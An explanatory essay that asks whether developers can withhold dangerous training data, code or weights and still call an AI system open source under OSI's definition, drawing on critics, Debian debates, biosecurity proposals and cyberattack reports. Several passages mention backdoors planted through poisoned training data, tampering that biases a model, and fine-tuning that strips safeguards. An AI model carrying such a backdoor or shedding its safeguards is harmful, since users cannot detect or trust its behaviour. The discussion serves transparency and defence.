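# Can an AI system withhold dangerous components and still count as open source?

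## What the Open Source AI Definition requires and what it lets developers withhold

Open source software is software that anyone may use, study, modify and share without asking permission. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit organisation, maintains the Open Source Definition, which sets the conditions a program must meet to be called open source. In October 2024 OSI published a counterpart for artificial intelligence, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), version 1.0. It lets developers keep some training data private and still call the system open source, provided they describe the data in detail.

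OSI made this allowance with medical records and copyrighted text in mind. Some developers instead withhold a model, or parts of what goes into it, because releasing them might help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network. Whether they can do this and still call the system open source depends first on what OSI wrote, which includes very little about danger.

Whether an AI system counts as open source can affect how it is regulated. The European Union's AI Act contains exemptions for open source AI, but legislators struggled to define the systems they meant to exempt, according to the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025). Companies that build on another developer's model also need to check it for copyright problems, bias or data that an attacker has planted, which they can do only if that developer has disclosed enough. OSI observed in *The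 AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that many people distrust partial releases because they don't know what the developer withheld or why. Stefano Maffulli, who led OSI when it wrote the OSAID, treats the label as pass or fail, so a developer cannot claim to be mostly open source.

### The parts of an AI system and the four freedoms

To build a modern AI model, developers collect training data, such as text, images or medical scans, and write code that cleans and filters the data and then runs the training. Training produces the weights, also called parameters, which are numbers that determine how the model responds. A model often has billions of them. Anyone who has the weights and a little more code can run the model and adjust it by training it a bit more on new examples. But someone who has only the weights will find it hard to learn why the model behaves as it does, and cannot rebuild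 it with some of the data removed.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) based the goals of its AI definition on the free software movement's four freedoms. According to OSI's report on the drafting process, participants at workshops in Monterey, Raleigh and Addis Ababa adapted these freedoms to AI in late 2023. People must be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it (including to change its output) and share it with or without changes.

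The Open Source Definition requires developers to supply a program's source code because people who have only the finished product can do little to modify it. The code must be in the preferred form for modification, which is the form a programmer would choose to work from. When OSI began its work on AI in 2022, nobody had a clear answer to what that form was for a trained model, and most of the later dispute over data is about this question.

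### Exclusion, withholding and restriction

A developer who worries about danger can do several different things, and public argument often runs them together.

- **Exclusion** means leaving material out of training. A developer deletes papers on nerve agents from its collection before training starts, so the model never learns from them and there is nothing to withhold.
- **Withholding data** means training on material and then not publishing it. A hospital trains a diagnostic model on its patients' scans, releases the model and keeps the scans.
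- **Withholding code or weights** means keeping back the program that built the model, or the model itself. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights but typically keeps the training code; the company behind a closed model such as ChatGPT keeps the weights as well.
- **Use restriction** means publishing the components under a licence that forbids certain uses or users. The research collaboration BigScience did this with its language model BLOOM.

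The preliminary study *open source ai discovery* found that custom licences with use restrictions were increasingly common, especially for flagship models. Its examples include the licences of Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Grok.

### What a developer must release

OSI requires developers to provide data information, code and parameters before calling anything open source. All three are required whether the developer is releasing a complete system, a model or only a set of weights.

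Data information is a description of the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The developer must describe all the data used, including any "unshareable" data, and explain where it came from, what it covers, and how it was obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered. The developer must also list all training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties and say where to get it, even if others have to pay for it.

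The required elements do not include the datasets themselves. OSI also does not define "unshareable" in the OSAID, which matters a great deal when a developer wants to withhold something because it is dangerous.

*Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative's (OSI) defence of draft 0.0.8, compares the requirement to a recipe that discloses every ingredient, where the cook bought it and all the instructions. A description such as "a mix of web text and licensed sources" would fall far short. The draft referred to recreating the system "using the same or similar data". OSI dropped those words from version 1.0, but it still expects outsiders to be able to substitute their own data for any data they cannot obtain.

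The code requirement is stricter. Developers must publish the complete source code for training and running the system under an OSI-approved licence, and the code must fully specify how they processed and filtered the data. OSI's list includes validation and testing code, training settings, the tokenizer (which cuts text into units the model can process) and the model's architecture. Developers of ordinary software may use a proprietary compiler and still call their program open source. OSI treats training code differently because, unlike compilers, it doesn't follow standards.

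A developer may leave hazardous material out of the training data and still call the system open source, but it must publish the code that did the filtering. If that code contains a list of dangerous search terms, the list becomes public too.

Parameters are the third element. The developer must release the weights, and OSI suggests that intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) might belong with them. OSI asks for approved licences for code but approved "terms" for weights, because courts have not settled whether copyright covers weights. The terms may require people who modify the model to release their version on the same conditions, but they cannot limit what anyone does with it.

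### The four classes of data

The Open Source Initiative's main commentary on the definition, *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, sorts training data into classes by legal status. A developer may train on data from any class, but must give the public something different for each.

| Class | What it covers | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Data that anyone may copy, keep, change and pass on | Share the data |
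| Public | Data that others can inspect for as long as it stays available | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable | Data that others can acquire, possibly for a fee | Disclose it, with full details of where to get it |
| Unshareable | Non-public data that the developer cannot share "for explainable reasons", such as personal information | Describe it so closely that, for example, a hospital could build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients |

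OSI's FAQ is stricter about open data than the OSAID. In the definition, OSI asks for a list of publicly available data and its location, but in the FAQ it tells developers that they must share open data. A developer who links to someone else's public archive probably satisfies both. Whether a developer who owns a dataset and could publish it must do so depends on which text they follow.

### Why OSI allows any private data

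The Open Source Initiative's *Towards a definition of "Open Artificial Intelligence"* describes an early drafting meeting where participants asked whether a single patient's tumour scan should be among the open data. Patients may agree to let researchers train a model on their records without agreeing to make them public. If open source required publishing such data, medical AI could hardly ever be open source, and OSI wants it to be.

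Copyright raises a separate difficulty, because laws that permit training on a text often do not permit redistributing it, and they differ from country to country. Italy, for example, claims a state copyright in the statue of David. OSI also cites the Pile, the dataset used to train the language model Pythia. The Pile was taken offline after a claim of copyright infringement in the United States, although sharing it appears to be legal in Japan. OSI asked whether, if the open source label depended on the dataset, Pythia would be open source only in Japan, and whether it would have lost that status the day the Pile went offline. OSI also points to federated learning, a privacy technique in which the data stays on its owners' machines, so there is no central dataset to publish.

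The list also includes Indigenous knowledge, which communities often protect through customs that fit poorly with modern rules on rights and sharing. OSI's underlying worry is about competition. Closed developers train on whatever they can lawfully use, or think they can, and OSI believes that limiting open source developers to fully open data would leave them a tiny niche.

Most of these reasons are good, and the Pile example is hard to rebut. The niche argument is weaker because it is a forecast, and by 2025 OSI itself was reporting growth in open datasets. Critics reply that training data is a model's source code and that legal inconvenience doesn't change that. For the question of danger, it matters more that nearly all the reasons concern developers who aren't permitted to share, or can't be sure they are. OSI does not discuss developers who are free to share but judge that it would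 be wrong.

The drafting history supports this too. In early 2024, volunteers formed working groups on four systems (BLOOM, Llama 2, Pythia and the computer-vision library OpenCV) and voted on which components a person needs in order to exercise the four freedoms. They rated training code, architecture and weights as required, data-preparation code as "likely required", and training datasets as only "maybe required". OSI drew its line between the last two grades, and concedes that the line was arbitrary, a hypothesis to test in the next phase. The test was whether a definition that didn't require datasets would include Pythia and exclude Grok, Phi and Llama. OSI was working backward from the systems it wanted to qualify to a rule that would fit them. This is partly excusable because its board had asked for a definition with real examples, but the procedure gave participants little reason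 to think about hazardous data.

### Which models passed

In the validation phase, mostly in May 2024, volunteers reviewed thirteen systems whose makers described them as open. Most could not finish, because they could not find the documents they needed. From what they did complete, OSI drew up three groups:

- Pythia (from the research group EleutherAI), OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI), Amber and CrystalCoder (from the LLM360 project) and Google's T5 passed.
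- BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably pass if their developers changed the legal terms.
- Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, because they lacked required components, had incompatible terms, or both.

These results deserve some caution. The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, not the final text. Three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI, and LLM360 certified itself. Falcon's place is also puzzling. In its defence of draft 0.0.8, OSI had said that Falcon would fail even under an acceptable licence because its developer did not share data information, but according to the final list, a new licence would be enough. OSI says that the results "are not certifications of any kind" and that in future it will review only legal documents, not individual systems. Developers therefore decide for themselves whether their descriptions of the data are good enough.

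BLOOM's developers had published a great deal, and only a use restriction kept the model off the list of systems that passed. OSI reported no case of a developer withholding data because it was dangerous.

### Dangerous data under the definition

Suppose a developer trains a biology model on four sets of data, all hazardous to some degree: free online virology papers, a commercial database, records that a security law forbids the developer to distribute, and the developer's own unpublished experiments on how a virus spreads.

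The developer must name the papers and the database and say where to get them, even if they are dangerous, because the papers are public and the database is obtainable. The records covered by the security law are unshareable on any reading of the definition, because the developer would commit an offence by releasing them. The developer must still describe them, at least as far as the law allows.

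The unpublished experiments are the hard case because the FAQ supports opposite conclusions about what the developer must do with them. The developer owns them, and no law stops it from publishing them.

A developer who wants to withhold the experiments can point to the phrase "for explainable reasons". OSI uses the word "like" to give personal information as an example, and a risk of helping someone start an epidemic is at least as easy to explain as a risk to privacy. OSI's mention of Indigenous knowledge suggests that the reason need not be a statute. The OSAID is even more favourable to the developer, because it contains no test of why data is unshareable and no instruction to publish any dataset.

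However, the same FAQ sorts the classes of data by "their legal constraints", and the experiments are legally shareable. OSI also lists "all legally shareable data used in the training process" there as part of the preferred form for modification. The wording is deliberate, since OSI repeats it in *Clarifying Misunderstandings About the Open Source AI Definition*. On this reading, the developer must publish the experiments or give up the open source label.

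OSI addresses safety once, in reply to a question about why the OSAID never mentions it. OSI answers that responsible development is "a separate conversation" and that the definition puts no barriers in the way of developers who want to act responsibly. That second claim is hard to reconcile with the phrase about legally shareable data, because a duty to publish a dataset is a barrier for a developer who thinks publishing it would be irresponsible.

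It is therefore unclear whether a developer may withhold hazardous but lawful data. A developer who does so probably has the better argument, because the definition is authoritative and the FAQ is only commentary on it. But OSI has not ruled on this, and it may never have to, since it does not review individual systems.

A developer who wins this argument may withhold the experiments, but must still publish a description of them detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. OSI does not say whether "substantially equivalent" means a general match or a match in specific knowledge, such as how viruses spread. If a general match is enough, the developer can write a thinner description and leave out the most dangerous details, but if the rebuilt model has to match that specific knowledge, the description has to convey much of what made the data dangerous.

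The weights are a bigger problem because they contain whatever the model learned from the experiments, and the developer must release them to everyone, for any purpose. OSI has not created a class of unshareable weights or code. For example, a company might train a model to find security holes using a program that invents attacks for it to practise on. The attacks might count as data, which the company could try to describe without releasing, but the program that generates them looks like training code, which the company would have to publish in full.

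A licence clause that forbids work on biological weapons would conflict with the freedom to use the system for any purpose, even if the clause is sensible. The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) clearly allows developers to leave dangerous material out of the system, and it clearly rules out restricting use or withholding code or weights. The only option in doubt is withholding data because it is dangerous.

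### Where the definition stands in late 2026

OSI's description of the data exception has changed. In 2025 it told conference audiences that developers must provide the complete training data, or detailed information in its place "when distribution isn't possible". The virus experiments can be distributed, so that wording counts against withholding them. *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better*, which OSI published on 16 September 2026, omits the condition. It describes open source models as coming with their weights, their training code, and either the training data or "a detailed account" of how the developer put the data together. Taken literally, this would let a developer withhold data because it was dangerous, because it was a trade secret, or for no reason at all. However, a blog post explaining the subject to policymakers does not amend the definition, so its exact wording deserves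 little weight.

When OSI does discuss danger, it is mostly to oppose government limits on open models. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, its executive director, Duane O'Brien (2026), told members in August that American restrictions would not make such models disappear and would only leave Americans less able to study and secure them. His argument is about regulation and does not settle what a developer may choose to withhold.

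The definition's authority is also disputed. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the OSAID "did not gain support" and that the meaning of open source in AI remains unresolved. The first claim is too sweeping, since the Mozilla Foundation, the Eclipse Foundation, SUSE and Bloomberg all endorsed version 1.0 at its launch. But developers have still not put the definition into practice. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe that OSI asks for. These releases therefore fail the definition whether or not their developers withhold hazardous data.

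The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has begun consulting on the future of the OSAID. Its *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) invited people from universities, companies, governments and civil society to small discussions of the definition's effects and future. The discussions were under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. OSI scheduled the first salon for 21 October 2026 in Raleigh, North Carolina, and another for 27 October in Barcelona. It published an account of the first on 10 November. Version 1.0 of the definition was still current.

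## Whether withholding any training data forfeits the label

Some of OSI's critics think it should never have made an exception for private data. Their argument is short:

1. A work is open source only if its developer releases the preferred form for modification.
2. For a trained model, that form includes the training data.
3. A developer who withholds training data has therefore not released an open source system, whatever the reason.

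Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, holds that withholding any training data forfeits the label. FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* quotes him as saying that training data is a model's source code and must meet the original definition. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees, arguing that the data is how a model gets programmed.

If the argument works, a model whose training data is partly withheld is not open source, even if the reason is safety. A bank may have excellent reasons to keep its fraud-detection code secret, but those reasons don't make the code open source. Similarly, the developer with the unpublished virus experiments might be right to withhold them, but would still need to call the model something else. The critics ask only that developers who withhold dangerous data stop calling the resulting models open source.

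OSI accepts the requirement to release the preferred form but disputes that training data always belongs to it.

### How people modify a trained model

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that training data is not source code because nobody programs a model in the ordinary sense. Programmers write the Linux kernel and can rebuild it reliably, whereas a model acquires its abilities in training, and even its creators struggle to repeat that training. OSI adds that practitioners do not necessarily use the original data when they modify a trained model.

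Maffulli defended this in a thread on OSI's forum, *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. People mostly fine-tune models, which means training them a little further on new examples. Debian rebuilds software packages to check the build, but nobody does this with OLMo or Pythia, because retraining from scratch is expensive and would not produce an identical model.

This is a good account of what most people do, but it doesn't establish what they need. Programmers call a library far more often than they edit it, but they still need its source code when it has a bug. Maffulli conceded in the same thread that retraining could make sense for fixing bugs and security problems if other remedies cost more.

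If developers could withhold training data because people fine-tune models without it, they could withhold training code for the same reason. Maffulli's *What is Open Source AI* lists, among criticisms of the OSAID, the complaint that it is too restrictive, since people have built thousands of new models from Llama without its training code. OSI still requires training code, so it cannot use this argument to excuse withholding data unless it also drops the code requirement.

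The critics' case predates today's language models. In a message to a Debian mailing list, Ian Jackson argued that someone who dislikes a neural network's results cannot sensibly find and fix the problem by editing the weights, and cannot retrain the network without the data and training software, even with money to rent the hardware (Jackson 2018).

*The Missing Third Leg* gives a more recent example, OpenAI's speech-recognition model Whisper, which Sam had used to transcribe all eighteen of OSI's public meetings on the definition. OpenAI had released the model and its code under an open source licence, but almost none of the training data. Sam could use and share Whisper but could do little to study or change it beyond limited fine-tuning. An academic researcher replied that the missing data also prevents controlled experiments, because someone who changes the training method has to use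 different data as well and cannot tell which change improved the model. However, OpenAI also withheld the code that prepared the data, so Whisper would fail version 1.0 of the OSAID too and is not a fair test of it.

### Removing a flawed source

Suppose a developer trains a medical model on five hundred sources, and one of them, an outdated drug handbook, gives a dangerous dose for a common heart drug. A hospital notices the model repeating the dose.

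If the hospital has the data, it can search for the drug's name, trace the dose to the handbook and check the handbook for other errors. It can then delete the handbook and use the developer's code to train a new model from scratch on the other 499 sources, though this may be very expensive.

If the hospital has only the weights, it can fine-tune the model on examples with the correct dose, and the model will probably answer those questions correctly afterwards. But the hospital won't know that the handbook caused the error, so it has no reason to check the other drugs in it. The repair may also fail. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, ETH Zurich, 2026) reviews research on fine-tuning and on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget particular material. It concludes that both are unreliable and sometimes only make the flaw harder to detect. This is evidence against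 one data scientist's argument in the OSI thread that unlearning makes access to the original data unnecessary.

Under the OSAID the hospital might have a description of some sources in place of the data. How far this helps depends on where the handbook is:

- If the developer listed the handbook separately and the other 499 sources are all available, the hospital can leave it out and retrain. It never needs a copy.
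- If the handbook was part of a private collection that the developer described as "clinical reference works", the hospital may never find it.
- If the handbook was public but one of the other sources is private, the hospital can remove the handbook only by rebuilding the model without the private source too. It then loses whatever that source taught the model, although nothing was wrong with it.

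OSI says that others could fork a system by removing the private data and retraining on public data alone. A critic replied in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* that nobody can remove data from a training set they don't have, and that data about the data is not the information the original developers used. The critic overstates the first point, because someone who wants to remove all the private data can train on the rest. But anyone who wants to correct part of the private data, or keep it while changing something else, needs the data itself. A user could rebuild the biology model without seeing the virus experiments, but could not fix some other fault and keep what the model had learned from them. Shortly before OSI released version 1.0, Barker (2024) similarly argued that a definition that accepts data information in place of the full data would not secure the four freedoms.

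### Whether the rule allows exceptions

OSI comes close to conceding that training data is part of the preferred form, since its FAQ includes all the data that can legally be shared. But a dataset is just as useful for modifying a model whether or not the developer can legally share it. OSI's position makes more sense as an exception, where the data is part of the preferred form but OSI excuses developers who cannot legally share it.

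Free software has made exceptions before. The Open Source Initiative defended an early draft by pointing out that the GNU project, which develops a free operating system, tolerated programs that relied on proprietary system libraries. A critic answered in *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data* that people can still run the text editor Emacs on a proprietary system such as macOS and check how it behaves, whereas a model's training data affects everything it produces. The difference is real, because someone can swap one library for another without changing the editor, but reliably removing a dataset's influence from a model requires retraining it.

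An exception for legal obstacles would not cover the virus experiments. Maffulli stated OSI's rule this narrowly in *Data is the key to Open Source AI*, where the only exception is "unless legally impossible". Under that wording, OSI agrees with its strictest critics that a developer who withholds lawful data because it is dangerous must give up the open source label.

### Kühn, the Free Software Foundation and Debian

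Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software projects, objected in the week of the OSAID's release that the definition does not enable the public to reproduce the process of building AI systems (Kühn, 2024, *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*). He believes that publicly available, freely licensed training sets are the "ideal and preferred form for modification" of a language model.

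But Kühn does not claim to know that users' rights require such training sets. Kühn thinks that turning data into a table of numbers is philosophically much more complicated than compiling a program, that there may be room for compromise, and that finding the right line will take at least a decade. Kühn therefore wanted OSI to withdraw the definition and reissue it as recommendations, and planned to run for OSI's board on that promise. Maffulli's slides present this uncertainty as a sign that OSI's critics have not solved the problem either. That is fair, but the uncertainty also supports Kühn's complaint that OSI published a definition too soon.

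The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the non-profit behind the four freedoms, has a stricter standard for the label but is more accepting of using systems that fall short of it. According to an FSF statement quoted by FOSS Force, a machine learning application is free only if all its training data, and the scripts that process it, give users the four freedoms. The FSF accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold data such as medical records. It would still call that application nonfree, but says using it "could be ethically excusable" if it does a specialised job vital to society, such as diagnosing disease. The software components would still have to be free, and users would need to be able to train the system further, retrain it differently from scratch, or both.

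An OSI representative responded in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition* that OSI and the FSF agree on the essential point, that training data is not source code "in the usual sense". The FSF's slides for the 2025 FOSDEM conference support this. In them, the FSF states that the non-software parts of a machine learning system have no equivalent of source code, but it also calls for free training data and the ability to retrain from scratch. It derives these requirements directly from the freedoms to study and modify, so OSI does not rebut them by showing that data isn't literally source code. Slashdot's *Free Software Foundation Says 'Responsible AI' Licenses Which Restrict Harmful Uses* reported in April 2026 that the FSF still counts "complete training inputs" among the things users need.

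The FSF has not applied its reasoning to weapons or epidemics in these statements, but the extension seems straightforward. A model trained on secret virus experiments would be nonfree, and using it might be excusable if the work were important enough. Under this approach, a developer can act responsibly without any change to what "free" means. OSI, which wants medical AI to qualify as open source, has instead tried to make the label allow for good reasons to withhold data.

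Debian has come closest to turning the strict argument into a rule. It is a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, and OSI based the original Open Source Definition largely on Debian's Free Software Guidelines. In April 2025 the developer Mo Zhou proposed that models released without their original training data or training program should not count as free. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight seconders for the proposal, which would have kept such models out of "main", the core of Debian's software archive, but left open whether the "non-free" section could take them. According to an appendix, almost no useful existing model could enter "main" under the proposal.

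A Debian developer made the case for a strict standard in *Re: Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025). The developer wrote that weights are enough for some modifications but not all, and that they don't reveal how the makers built the model or labelled its data. The developer also considered training a classifier to recognise cats from copyrighted photographs to be probably fair use, but would still treat the classifier as proprietary software if the photographers had not agreed to free redistribution.

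Debian never voted on the proposal. Zhou withdrew it in May 2025, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was not ready, that people had had too little time to prepare alternatives, and that nobody knew which existing packages the rule would affect. One alternative, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025), would require models to offer the same freedom as everything else in the archive and developers to honour the licences of all the works they train on. Its proposer resubmitted it in February 2026, in *Re: GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026).

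Debian voted that August on whether contributors may use AI in their work. According to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026), the winning option neither endorses nor prohibits this, and it does not cover whether a model released without its training data is free. Debian's debate therefore shows substantial support for the strict view, but not a settled policy.

### Developers who release their data

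AI2 and EleutherAI have come close to what the strict critics ask. AI2 published Dolma, the dataset behind its OLMo models. People can still download the fully processed data that EleutherAI used to train Pythia. EleutherAI has since helped build the Common Pile, a collection of public-domain and openly licensed text.

Open datasets make it possible to check whether a model was trained on the questions in a test. *What's In My Big Data?* searched large open datasets for material from well-known benchmarks. According to a participant in the OSI thread, it found contamination affecting several benchmarks, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, which tests whether a system can tell what a pronoun refers to, and parts of the language tests GLUE and SuperGLUE. A model trained on the answers may look more capable than it is. A general description of the data would not have revealed this overlap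 unless the developer already knew about it. The result supports the freedom to study a model more than the freedom to modify it.

Critics in the thread disagreed over whether even these models pass. One argued that OLMo should fail because AI2 had released Dolma under a licence that restricted its use. After someone pointed out that AI2 had switched to an open licence, another critic accepted OLMo but still rejected Pythia because its data had no licence. A further reply was that Dolma's underlying data had the same problem, since AI2 had not checked the rights to everything in C4, a web dataset included in Dolma.

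They were applying two different tests, one for access to the data and the other for an open licence. The hospital in the example needs access so that it can delete the handbook and retrain, but it needs an open licence only if it wants to pass the data on. Requiring access is demanding but possible. Another participant cited StarCoder2, a model for writing code, as proof that developers can release all their data and tools. Requiring a clear licence for every document would exclude nearly every language model trained on the open web.

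EleutherAI nevertheless endorsed the OSAID, according to Capacity Media's *Show Your Training Data*, which quoted EleutherAI's executive director, Stella Biderman. An organisation can evidently publish its own data and still support a definition that doesn't require others to do so.

### Whether users can check the data against the weights

Some people want the data because they don't trust the developer. The Debian developer warns that a company could train a model to favour its own products, or those of anyone who paid for it, and that such tampering would be much harder to find without the data. Zhou planned to build a small model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input, and ask how anyone would repair it by editing its matrices.

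Zingg and colleagues argue that releasing the data helps less than people expect. With ordinary software, a user can compile the published code and compare the result bit by bit with the distributed program. Training a language model twice on the same data with the same code generally produces different weights, and few organisations could afford the second run. A user therefore has no practical way to confirm that the published weights came from the published data.

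The review considers several technical remedies, none of them ready for the largest models. Proof-of-learning, in which the developer supplies evidence of the training run, is too fragile. Zero-knowledge proofs, which would verify the run mathematically, require too much computing from the developer. Other researchers have made verifiable training work for models with about a billion parameters, but the person checking needs a lot of computing power. Developers could also train inside secure hardware that signs a record of the data and the resulting weights. So far this works only for small models and fine-tuning, and users would have to trust the chip manufacturer instead of the developer.

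Even if a developer releases the data it actually used, that data may hide an attack. A few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, and the datasets are too large for anyone to inspect closely. Full release still constrains a dishonest developer, who must hide any tampering from people who can search the data and retrain parts of the model. But users must still trust the developer, so the argument from trust is weaker than the comparison with software suggests.

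The argument from modification still holds, because the hospital is going to replace the old weights and so doesn't have to prove where they came from. It needs data it can edit and code it can run. Zingg and colleagues strengthen this argument by concluding that only retraining from scratch can make a user certain that a flaw is gone. Most users can't afford that, and a retrained model may still produce harmful answers, but even a hospital that raises the money can't retrain the model if the developer has withheld the data.

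### Nearly complete releases

Zingg and colleagues consider OSI's approach to open data too loose, but they still call a model fully transparent if its developer releases the weights, the training pipeline and all or a large percentage of the training data. Their examples include Hugging Face's SmolLM3, although a small fraction of its data is not public, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3, although NVIDIA lacked the right to redistribute some of the data.

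Under the strict argument, NVIDIA's release and SmolLM3 both fail. OSI accepts the kind of reason NVIDIA gives, provided that NVIDIA describes the missing data in enough detail and meets the other requirements. SmolLM3 is harder to judge because the review gives no reason for its missing data.

Denying a model the open source label over a few withheld files seems harsh if those files make no difference to anyone trying to change the model. Someone who wants to remove a biased news site from a huge web dataset could probably retrain without them and get much the same model. The strict critics can reply that outsiders have no way to know this, because they cannot see what is missing, and that a rule requiring "nearly all" of the data is much harder to enforce than one requiring all of it.

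The percentage of data withheld is a poor measure of how much the omission matters. If a few documents can plant a backdoor, a small gap can hide something important. The review also cites evidence that fine-tuning on private or specialised data can greatly improve a model's performance. The virus experiments might be a tiny share of the biology model's training data but supply most of its information about how that virus spreads. Someone improving the model's grammar would barely need them, but someone studying or correcting its information about the virus would lack the most important data.

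## Withholding components because they are dangerous

Someone might use the developer's unpublished virus experiments to start an epidemic, which is a reason for secrecy separate from privacy or copyright. A public release is permanent, because the developer cannot get back the copies of weights or data that strangers have made. People who take this worry seriously therefore argue that if a component would make it easier to kill large numbers of people or shut down essential services, the developer should keep it private or share it only with people it has vetted.

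Seger and colleagues made an early version of this case in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They argued that some models would soon be too dangerous to open source, and that developers could get many of the benefits of open sourcing in other ways, such as by releasing a model in stages or giving outside researchers controlled access.

It is hard to dispute that releases are permanent. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that outsiders can consistently undo safeguards inside a model with a few hundred steps of further training or fewer, so developers cannot rely on those safeguards either. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor how people use the model, block some requests and close accounts. The disagreement is over which components add enough danger to justify withholding them.

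### Risk tiers for pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes deciding which biological data to withhold by sorting newly created pathogen data into five tiers, according to what an AI model could learn from it. The lowest tier contains the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. The second covers data that would teach a model the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. The third covers data on how viruses might cause pandemics in animals, and the fourth covers data on traits of human viruses, such as how easily they spread. The top tier covers data on variants more dangerous than the natural ones.

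Access rules become stricter with each tier. The strictest tools include trusted research environments, where approved researchers send their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way. The proposal would also lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen causing a significant outbreak, because fast sharing matters most then.

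The virus experiments would probably fall into one of the top two tiers. If a government wrote those tiers into law, the experiments would become unshareable on any reading of the OSAID, which would settle the question OSI left open about hazardous but lawful data. But Bloomfield and colleagues also want these research environments to block the export of weights from models trained on highly hazardous data. The same law could therefore excuse a developer from publishing its data and stop it from publishing the weights, which OSI requires it to publish.

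The proposal could still help open source developers. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that people have less reason to fear open models if attackers cannot get the data needed to retrain them for harm. This depends on their assumption that a model needs closely related data to acquire a dangerous ability. They admit that several models already predict how well viruses will do from genetic sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the tiers if models learned to generalise well enough from such data.

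### Marginal risk and defences elsewhere

Supporters of open models reply that releasing a dangerous component may not make the world much more dangerous. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from existing tools and information. They proposed assessing what the threat is, how large the risk was before, how good existing defences are, what evidence there is that open models make things worse, and how easily defenders could respond. They found too little research to say how much open models added to most kinds of misuse.

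Judging a release by the risk it adds is sensible, and it sometimes favours secrecy. Publishing the virus experiments would add little risk if they repeated results already published in a journal. If nobody else has done them, almost all the risk comes from publishing them. The test works less well for gradual change, because each new model may add only slightly to the risk from the one before, while ten releases together add a great deal.

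François, Péran and colleagues (2025) make a more positive case for openness in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*. Their report came out of the Columbia Convening, a meeting of more than 45 experts that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. They argue that openness lets outsiders examine models and develop their own fixes, and that safety depends at least as much on the whole system as on the model. For example, a company that builds a chatbot on an open model can add a filter that blocks dangerous answers.

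That works if the company wants the chatbot to be safe. But an attacker who runs the model on their own computer can leave the filter out, so defences against attackers have to be outside the AI system. In biology, for example, companies that make DNA to order can check orders for dangerous sequences. However, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, warn that these checks often look for similarity to known threats, and that AI can design sequences that work the same way but look quite different.

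Their review also finds mixed evidence on how much AI adds to biological risk. In a randomised study of 153 people, language models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In a 2026 study of computer-based tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The difference makes sense because a model can analyse a sequence for someone but cannot give them manual skill or years of laboratory practice. The marginal risk may therefore grow as laboratories automate more of the physical work.

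Biologists do not seem to hold back their more dangerous AI tools. Chan and colleagues cite an assessment of 57 leading AI tools for biology, which found that 61.5% of the potentially dangerous ones were fully open source and that a tool's potential for misuse was not correlated with how accessible it was. These findings suggest that developers rarely apply either the safety case or the marginal risk test, though they don't show that any of those releases caused harm.

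### Cyberattacks in late 2026

Cyberattacks provide some recent evidence from outside the laboratory. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the NCSC said attacks had become cheaper largely because hacking software was widely available, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These resellers sell unauthorised access to closed models.

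Both sides can use this report. The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and gained no new capability from the tools, which supports the view that open models add little marginal risk. Some attackers were also using closed models, so withholding weights would not have stopped them. But making known attacks easier to carry out is a marginal risk too. An attacker who could already break into one company a week and can now attempt fifty is a much greater threat, even if every technique is old. The developer of a closed model can also cut off a reseller once it finds one, but nobody can cut off attackers' access to a model they have downloaded.

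Supporters of open models often compare them to published security tools. François and colleagues quote the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which said that most security experts think publishing such tools helps defenders more than attackers. The NCSC says that the software behind the recent attacks was originally meant for red teaming, in which organisations test their own defences by attacking them. CISA may still be right on balance, but these attacks are a clear example of the harm that publishing security tools can do. Zingg and colleagues likewise conclude that openness can favour attackers.

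None of this is a reason to withhold training data in particular. To run a model, an attacker needs its weights or access to someone else's copy, but not its training data.

### Deep Ignorance and the case for exclusion

If most of the danger is in the weights, a developer who wants to release them has to make them less dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues at EleutherAI, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested whether leaving hazardous material out of the training data would do this.

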